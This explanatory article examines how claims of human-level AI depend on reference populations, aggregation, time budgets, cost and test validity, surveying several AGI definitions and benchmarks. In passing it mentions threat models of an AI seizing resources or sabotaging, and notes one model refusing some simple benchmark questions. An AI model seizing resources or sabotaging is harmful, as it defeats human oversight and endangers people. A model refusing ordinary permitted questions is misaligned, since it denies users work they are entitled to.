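# How to Define Human-Level AI: Reference Populations and Time Budgets in Capability Benchmarks

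## What a claim of human-level ability has to specify

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a person can do. The term overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system as intelligent as humans over a broad range of tasks, rather than only at chess, for example. Researchers look for evidence of either one mostly in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is evidence of human-level ability only when compared with human performance, and the result depends on who the people are, how long they work and under what conditions.

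The best-known claims of 2026 did not include such a comparison. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognize the moment AGI arrived. He now thought that either the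 previous model, Astra, or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", a claim that depends on other people's definitions as well as on the models.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and this was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a threshold.

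Huang had come closer to a test in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered that it was possible now, but he read the terms narrowly. TechSpot quotes him as adding, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." On that reading, a company that was briefly worth that much and then collapsed would count. Most people would fall far short of this standard, but it is well below what it takes to run a lasting business. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That claim leaves out the generality in "artificial general intelligence."

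### The parts of the comparison

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both definitions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. In response to the second definition, she asked which humans it meant, what the systems would be smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools.

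Her first question matters most, because people answer it differently without noticing. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same magazine that he would expect to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, compared the model only with himself. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra only did faster what he could do on his own. Both men may be right, because they chose different reference populations, meaning the people the comparison is supposed to represent.

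After choosing a reference population, whoever makes the claim still has to reduce many people's scores to one number. That number could be the average, a percentile such as the 75th, the best individual's score, or the score of a team that pools its answers.

A claim also has to specify the time, tools and context available to each side. People usually do better on hard problems with more time, so the claim needs a time budget, the maximum time each side may take. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time people need for a task as a measure of its length. Tools can affect the results of both sides. Testing lawyers without a law library wouldn't show how well they normally perform, and a model's score can depend heavily on the software that connects it to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with one such program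 and 99.9% with another. Context, which is what a worker already knows about a particular project, is harder to equalize. An engineer who has worked on one company's code for five years has an advantage over any newcomer, human or machine.

An average score can obscure how reliable a model is. A model that scores 70% may solve the same 70 questions out of 100 on every attempt, or it may have a 70% chance of solving each question on each attempt. In the second case, its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A single test run does not distinguish between the two cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to an employer who needs the same job done every day.

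The choice of tasks determines how general the claim is. Musser separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares mainly about generality, argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Someone who demands expert performance on every task could still disagree with him in 2026 without disputing any fact about the models. A claim can also specify the number of tasks. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and proposed success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

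A claim that an AI system has human-level ability must also count only that system's own successes. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society noted that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalized and checked it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found the proof.

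### One score and several verdicts

Whether a model counts as human-level depends on which people it is compared with and how their results are combined. In an invented example, a model scores 70% on a test of 100 questions. Members of the public average 30%, and professionals in the field average 65%. The best individual tested scores 90%. A panel of professionals scores 95% if a question counts as solved when any member solves it.

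| Standard | Human score | Verdict on a model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 30% | Far above human level |
| Average professional | 65% | Slightly above human level |
| Best individual | 90% | Well below human level |
| Pooled panel | 95% | Further below human level |

A press release could correctly describe this model as better than professionals, and a skeptic could just as correctly reply that it loses badly to the best of them.

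The averages don't show what share of each group the model beats. If nearly everyone in the public scores close to 30%, the model beats nearly everyone. But the average would also be 30% if three-quarters of people scored 15% and the rest scored 75%, and then a quarter of the public would beat the model. The spread of scores matters for professionals too. If their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, a model that scores 70% beats about 69% of them. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it beats about 60%.

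A panel's score depends on how its members' answers are combined. If a question counts as solved when any member solves it, a panel whose members know different things can outscore its best member. Under a majority vote, the same panel might score below its best member, because the others can outvote the one person who is right.

Changing the test conditions can change whether a model counts as human-level, even when it is compared with the same people. Suppose the professionals had one hour and would average 80% with a full day. The model is then above the professional standard at one hour but below it at one day, unless it also improves with more time.

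### Human-level at any cost and at human cost

A claim of human-level ability also has to specify cost. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes two meanings that ordinary usage conflates. Under the first, an AI is human-level if it can reproduce what a human does at any cost and speed, even for ten billion dollars a year. Under the second, it must be able to replace a human, which means it costs no more than the human and works in the same situations.

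AI Impacts uses the any-cost sense for questions about how people will react to human-level AI, and whether such a system would seize resources illicitly and cause destruction, because one very expensive system is enough to raise either question. The human-cost sense is relevant to the replacement of workers, very fast economic growth, and, when developers pay for the work by legitimate means, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce still better systems. A firm with an engineer on $200,000 a year has no reason to buy an equally good AI for $10 million. A labor economist can therefore ignore that system for now, though it still matters to someone worried about sabotage.

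The length of the gap between the two is hard to estimate. AI Impacts observed, on a page last revised in 2022, that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which would suggest a short delay. But an early human-level system might be both more expensive and much slower, and the group concluded that it could not make a useful estimate.

Two surveys of AI experts, from 2016 and 2022, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers adopt. This definition specifies the cost requirement and the range of tasks, but not whether a machine must beat the typical worker or the best one.

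Requiring human-level performance on every task is a strict condition. A machine at least as good as people at each separate skill would be much better than people at many of them, so the first system to qualify would in practice be superhuman. AI Impacts rejects a looser definition, which counts a machine as human-level when it is worth as much as a human worker, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and a microscope could then qualify. AI Impacts also considers an AI that takes over all hairdressing by offering slightly worse but far cheaper haircuts. This AI would replace every hairdresser and still not be human-level under a strict definition.

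### What a score measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on the same tasks that the AI system receives. People who are paid to attempt the tasks are called baseliners. A baseline from a small group is only a rough estimate. If the 65% in the example came from ten professionals whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average (the typical error due to chance in who took part) would be 15 divided by the square root of 10, or about 4.7 points, which is nearly as large as the model's five-point lead.

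A precise baseline is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. When Brockman publicized Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, Walsh replied that the benchmark covers fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, a specific part of general intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test of general intelligence as a whole. Johnson goes further and sees no definition of AGI stable enough to build a measurement on, which she calls "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her objection is strongest against the term AGI and weaker against narrower claims, such as that a model outscores the average newly qualified doctor on a given medical examination, where the ability and the comparison group are both clear.

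Test designers also distinguish between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scoring. Norm-referenced scoring places a test-taker relative to other test-takers, as a percentile does. Criterion-referenced scoring uses a fixed requirement, as a driving test does, so the other candidates' performance doesn't affect who passes. "Human-level" is essentially norm-referenced, although it sounds like a fixed requirement. If the professionals in the example improve to 75% next year, the unchanged model drops from above their level to below it. Testers can prevent this by freezing the baseline at 65%, but the standard then describes the professionals of one particular year. Where they freeze it is partly a matter of convention. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser, and he expected machines to go past it.

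### Why forecasters fix the standard first

A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2027 is neither true nor false until someone specifies what would count as human-level. If the invented model appeared in 2026, the forecast would be right if the standard were the public's average score and wrong if it were the best individual's. Anyone who chose the standard afterward would also be deciding whether the forecast was right. Forecasters can't be scored without an agreed outcome either. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not.

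Forecasting sites publish resolution criteria, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes as the small print on what counts as the event happening. Metaculus, one such site, has run two questions on when general AI will arrive, each with different criteria. In July 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a general one. The forecasts are about three years apart because the two questions set different standards.

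The criteria for the weaker system use both relative and fixed scoring. On the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, a system has to reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. It also has to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, a fixed requirement that doesn't depend on other players' scores. The question's text also names a reference population, describing all the criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person. Forecasters are predicting only the date when one system passes this set of tests. Careful wording does not settle whether such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent, which is a question of construct validity.

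Criteria can also be precise without measuring ability. In June 2026 Struct listed a market on the betting site Polymarket that would pay out, with no test of ability, if OpenAI or an official representative announced by the end of the year that the company had created AGI. Even whether such an announcement has been made can be hard to judge. At his briefing, Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed AGI had been reached but declined to make the declaration formal.

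## The general population as the standard

In ordinary speech, "human-level" suggests a typical person rather than an expert. Three research teams have tried to define this standard precisely. One chose a well-educated adult, another chose adults who finished secondary school, and the third chose everyone alive.

### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of that person's skills. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by finding which scores rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and many narrow ones, such as induction.

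Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it and give each a maximum of 10%, so that a system scoring 100% is an AGI. Within a domain, narrower abilities share the points. Induction is worth 4 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, and planning is worth 1. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
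| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now well behind the best available, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer scores on the project's website.

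The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, which most people with a college degree have not. It is still meant to represent one person's range rather than the pooled knowledge of all educated people, and it excludes specialized professional know-how. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in its version of the human taxonomy, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues omit physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs.

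GPT-5's score of 57% adds up the tasks it can do and is not the percentage of people it outperformed. Anyone may grade a system, using the best tests available at the time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates this definition highly for naming its reference population precisely and for drawing on tests with established population norms. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

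### Adults with a secondary education

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose measuring actual people instead of describing a reference person. They object that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their human baseline would come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want a wide sample, but they limit it by age and schooling because they also want to know how systems will handle real situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

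The people and the AI system would attempt the same private tasks under matched conditions. The evaluators would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. Eight faculties are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Speed is one of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately from the faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

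They describe three possible results. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. So far they have published only profiles of invented systems and no scores for real models. DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* framework used percentiles of skilled adults.

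The two teams also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, and would test it with its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a very long transcript of earlier work, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. They regard both as workarounds that fail on tasks needing weeks of accumulated experience. A model that answers a question about last Tuesday by searching its notes might therefore pass one team's memory test and fail the other's. Burnell and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a history test taken with internet access measures searching rather than memory. At a minimum, they require that people get the same tools.

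### The whole world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the largest possible reference population: everyone alive, including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. They grade the questions first and the AI systems afterward. If p is the share of humanity that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

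level = −log_B(p)

where the base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2.

Suppose that 1% of humanity could solve a certain algebra problem, and that half of a sample of university students solve it. Its level is −log₁₀(0.01) = 2. Someone who used the students as the reference population would get −log₁₀(0.5), or about 0.3, and would file the problem among the easy ones. The gap of 1.7 levels corresponds to a factor of 50 in the success rate. A model that solves half of all such problems is an average student by the second reckoning and far beyond the ordinary person by the first. (When they calibrate the scales, Romero and colleagues add half a level to every question, which would put this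 one at 2.5. The constant leaves the distances between questions unchanged.)

Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so they estimate p in several steps. They begin with questions for which human success rates exist, from five sources:

- PISA, an international school test of 15-year-olds;
- TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for fourth and eighth graders;
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests that resemble IQ tests;
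- a two-minute reasoning test that UK Biobank, a British health study, gave to adults aged 40 to 69;
- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions that 189 British and American residents answered.

They drop every question that needs a picture and mark each answer simply right or wrong.

In the second step, a language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, knowledge of several kinds, and task features such as length. A question may demand a lot of arithmetic but hardly any attention. The scales come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The rating model sees the question and the scoring rules but no AI system's answers. Each question gets one number per scale, so questions from unrelated tests can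 be compared, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains.

The third step is to extrapolate from the test takers to the world's population. The researchers give a language model the question, its correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar exam conditions. One PISA question, for example, gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and asks how fast he walks if his pace is 0.80 meters. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right. To estimate the worldwide percentage, the model has to allow for groups such as small children, adults who have forgotten their algebra, and people who had little schooling. Romero and colleagues put the questions to five models, using 27 wordings of the prompt. They then convert the estimated percentages into levels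 and check how well the method works.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

The check tests a smaller extrapolation than estimating the success rate of the world population. That rate is unknown, so the researchers gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or one country's students, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers knew.

The language models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, depending on the model, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. Using the subgroup's unadjusted rate as the estimate for the whole sample gives an average error of about 7 points on ICAR, so the models roughly halved the error there. On TIMSS the unadjusted rate gives an error of about 13 points; two of the five models did slightly better than that and three did worse. The models' TIMSS estimates also correlated less strongly with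 the true rates (0.53 to 0.71) than the unadjusted country figures did (0.83). The two sets of TIMSS figures don't cover exactly the same countries, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the adjustment helped on TIMSS.

The same error also distorts the level more for rare abilities, because the scale is logarithmic. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 46%, the level rises from 0.30 to 0.34. If the true rate is 5% and the estimate is 1%, it rises from 1.3 to 2.0. The rarer abilities are the ones that would distinguish an exceptional system from a competent one.

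The models' estimates for the world population varied widely. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the participants' actual success rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34. If half of the participants solved a question, lowering that rate by these amounts would give world rates of 33% and 16%, or levels of about 0.5 and 0.8, and nobody knows which is closer to the true rate.

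Another reason to doubt that language models know enough about people in general is that the TIMSS extrapolation worked much better for some countries than for others. Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well it worked. One cluster, which included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, had an average correlation of about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the models' estimates were almost useless for predicting which questions were harder. The researchers argue that the method weakens predictably with cultural distance or an unfamiliar curriculum, rather than at random, and that this pattern is a useful diagnostic. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best, and the extrapolation is meant to cover them.

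*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports similar results in its review of attempts to use language models in place of human test-takers. The models often rank questions by difficulty fairly well, though this varies widely between subjects and tests. However, they misjudge how hard the questions are in absolute terms. On a national school test in Brazil with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. Those models took the test themselves, without a human success rate to start from, so their task was harder than the one Romero and colleagues set.

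The human data are also skewed. Psychologists call many of their usual participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The main ICAR sample included nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but about three-quarters of them lived in the United States, most were students, and their average age was 26. PISA covers dozens of countries but tests only 15-year-olds who are in school. The other two definitions have similar problems. The sample that Burnell and colleagues propose excludes people without a secondary education by design, and they do not specify which countries it should represent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and tied to particular cultures. One of their history questions asks about the US civil rights movement, which a well-educated Indonesian might never have studied.

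Romero and colleagues reply that a scale needs a fixed reference more than a perfect one. The meter and the degree Celsius began as conventions, and people can now use them to measure any length or temperature. Researchers could likewise compare students, older adults and AI systems on scales anchored to humanity. Romero and colleagues also expect better language models and more human data to reduce the errors. The five models they used all date from 2025. But the comparison with the meter holds only once the reference is stable, and at present a question's level depends on which language model estimates it.

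### Unequal steps between levels

ADeLe's designers assumed a base of 10 for every ability, so that each level would be ten times rarer than the one below. To test this, Romero and colleagues selected, for each ability, the questions rated at least as high on that ability as on any other, and averaged their estimated difficulty at each level. They then fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line has slope m, the base is 10^m, so a slope of 1 would confirm the assumption.

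The bases ranged from about 1.3 to 32. The last column of this table shows how two further levels would change a success rate of 50%.

| Ability or feature | Base | Success rate two levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a competent person) | 32 | 0.05% |
| Attention | 17 | 0.2% |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1.9% |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 5% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 17% |
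| Comprehension | 1.6 | 20% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 31% |

An uncorrected "level 4" therefore means very different things for different abilities. A system that goes from level 2 to level 4 in attention passes nearly everyone who could manage level 2, while the same improvement in spatial reasoning takes it past only about a third of those who could manage level 2. After making the scales comparable, Romero and colleagues concluded that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

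The exact bases are less reliable than the finding that they differ, because they rest on the language models' estimates of world success rates, which have the errors described above. For understanding other people's minds, the fitted line sloped downward, which would mean that questions at higher difficulty levels were easier. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions at the upper levels. The low base for spatial reasoning comes from questions without pictures, and people may find spatial problems much harder or easier when they can see them.

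### Uneven profiles and the average person

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Researchers call such a profile jagged, and it makes any single total misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their definition requires the full range of abilities, so this system would not be an AGI, although it could qualify under a rule based on averages.

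Researchers have offered several explanations for the unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models do best where they can draw on vast amounts of training data, as in knowledge and writing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasizes missing abilities such as metacognition. A person who keeps failing usually notices and tries something else, so they can recover from repeated errors even if a machine is better at each step. A model that is very good on average can still be hard to use if users can't tell in advance which tasks it will do badly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

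People have uneven profiles too, which complicates the idea of an average person. Half of a sample scores above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people do so on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one person in 1,000. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but still well below half. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore have a more even profile than most people in the sample. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above all ten medians as matching at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system may outscore different people at reasoning than at social cognition.

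This makes "above the median on everything" a harder test than "as good as an ordinary person" suggests. A plumber who is gifted at spatial problems but has a poor memory for faces would fail it. Defenders of the test can answer that they are measuring generality, and that a system replacing people in many different jobs can't rely on choosing work that suits it, as people do. Romero and colleagues also reject the idea of a standard human capability, and say that separate scales let us describe both people and machines as profiles.

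Including babies and people with dementia in the reference population also makes "human-level" easier to reach than it would be against healthy, educated adults, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the tests mean the same for machines

A deeper objection applies to all three definitions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a human test to a language model with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and weight a test's questions by studying how a particular population answers them, so the same questions may not measure the same trait in something outside that population.

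The technical condition is measurement invariance. Write ξ for a person's true level of a trait, X for their answers and g for the group they belong to. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once the true level of the trait is fixed, knowing someone's group tells you nothing more about how they will answer. A word problem about baseball scores breaks the condition if people who have never seen the game do worse on it than equally good mathematicians who have.

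Test scores could be even less reliable as a guide to a machine's other abilities. Among people, repeating a long string of digits backward is a sign of good working memory, which also helps with mental arithmetic and following an argument. A language model can do it because the digits are still in its input. Its score accurately records how it did on the task, but may not predict how well it does arithmetic or follows an argument.

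The direct evidence comes mostly from tests of personality and attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not show the structure of traits found in people. Sühr and colleagues also cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which found that tests of sexism, racism and morality do not carry over to models, because the scores failed to match how the models behaved in other tasks. This evidence is weaker against tests of ability, such as arithmetic, because their questions have correct answers and those about personality and attitudes do not.

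The strongest reply is to make a narrower claim, as Romero and colleagues do when they say that their scales measure the probability of succeeding at particular tasks, not sentience or general worth. If a system solves problems that 1% of humanity can solve, that result holds however the system works internally. Burnell and colleagues also do not assume that machines work like people, and they want tests of real deployments as well as cognitive tests. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models.

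The objection still applies when someone generalizes from the tested tasks to others. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows how easily this happens. A model does well on a broad set of tests, people take the score as a sign of general reasoning, and they then expect a product built on the model to do professional legal work. Each step needs its own evidence. Vendors advertised that the design of their legal research tools prevented invented material, but a later evaluation found such errors on more than 17% of queries. *A Definition of AGI* is more vulnerable to this objection than the other two proposals, because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to establish whether systems have the underlying human abilities, not only whether they pass the tests.

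### Easy questions, answered every time

An AI system that matched ordinary people in general should be able to answer the questions they find easy, and do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 short questions. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

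The researchers, all at Google, ran each of 18 models six times on every question. They calculated the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try, and the chance that it answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure and averaged 86% on the second. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Among lower-ranked models, small gaps on the first measure became larger on the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was about 7 points behind Astra on the first and 29 points behind on the second, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

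If Astra's 2.2% error rate had been spread at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it repeatedly failed the same few questions. Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so nearly all its errors were consistent failures rather than run-to-run variation. Across all 18 models, the two contributed about equally to the shortfall.

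The exam has less data on people than on the models. Four people attempted each original question without tools, and the researchers discarded questions that fewer than three of them solved. On the questions that passed every check, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly. If people's errors were random, a person with that accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. People's errors may well cluster too, so the true figure could be far higher, but the exam gives no evidence that people are more consistent than the models. It does show that the models are less reliable than many users would expect on such simple tasks, where they would expect near-perfect results.

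The questions are also not a fair sample of everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept an original or a variant only if at least one model in a test panel failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final evaluation came out after the questions were complete, so the selection did not target them directly, but it still favored the kinds of question that AI systems tend to fail.

The tasks that were hardest for people differed sharply from those that were hardest for models. On the original questions, before the researchers removed the ones people found hard, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). Models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.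 More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on whole families fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

Romero and colleagues treat human difficulty as a reasonable guide to machine difficulty, citing experiments with addition and anagrams in which both people and language models did worse as the problems got harder. The negative correlation does not refute this, partly because of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions and partly because separate scales allow a system to be strong in one ability and weak in another. A question about steaming mugs can be near level 0 on a visual scale, and a model that fails it would get a low visual level. But Romero and colleagues left out every question that needs a picture, so their calibration does not yet cover the ability in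 which *Humanity's First Exam* found models weakest.

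## Experts and professionals as the standard

Tests of AI on work tasks usually compare it with people who are already good at those tasks. "Expert level" could mean that a system matches a given percentile of people who have the skill, matches the typical member of a profession, beats the best individual alive, or beats the best person in every field at once.

### Skilled adults and the best in the world

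Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the percentile standard as part of Levels of AGI, Google DeepMind's framework for ranking AI systems. It has five levels above ordinary software:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
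| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested. For example, a system's English writing would be compared only with that of literate adults fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so it can be weaker at a few.

The word "skilled" can cover very different groups. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and that all of them outperform everyone who can't. A system that matches the median programmer is at the 95th percentile of all adults. But if professionals are the best fifth of programmers, the same system is worse than every professional. Morris and colleagues don't say how much skill an adult needs to count as skilled, and they don't always compare systems with skilled adults. They rated the image generator DALL-E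 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, which is weak evidence of how it compared with trained illustrators.

They also proposed no benchmark and left open what share of tasks a general system must master. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They instead proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

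The levels do help compare other definitions. Morris and colleagues match many older definitions of AGI to the Competent level, at the 50th percentile, and OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level, at the 99th.

Beating the best individual is harder than reaching the 99th percentile, because in a profession of a million people, 10,000 are above that percentile. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, at the Exceptional level. They reserve Superhuman for later chess programs such as Stockfish, which no person can match.

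When a standard based on the best human covers many fields, it stops describing any one person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines superintelligence in *AI Futures Model* (2025) as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The best humans at different tasks are different people, as in this invented example:

| | Law | Medicine | Programming | Average |
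|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best lawyer | 95 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| Best doctor | 35 | 95 | 20 | 50 |
| Best programmer | 25 | 30 | 95 | 50 |
| AI model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Best score in each field | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

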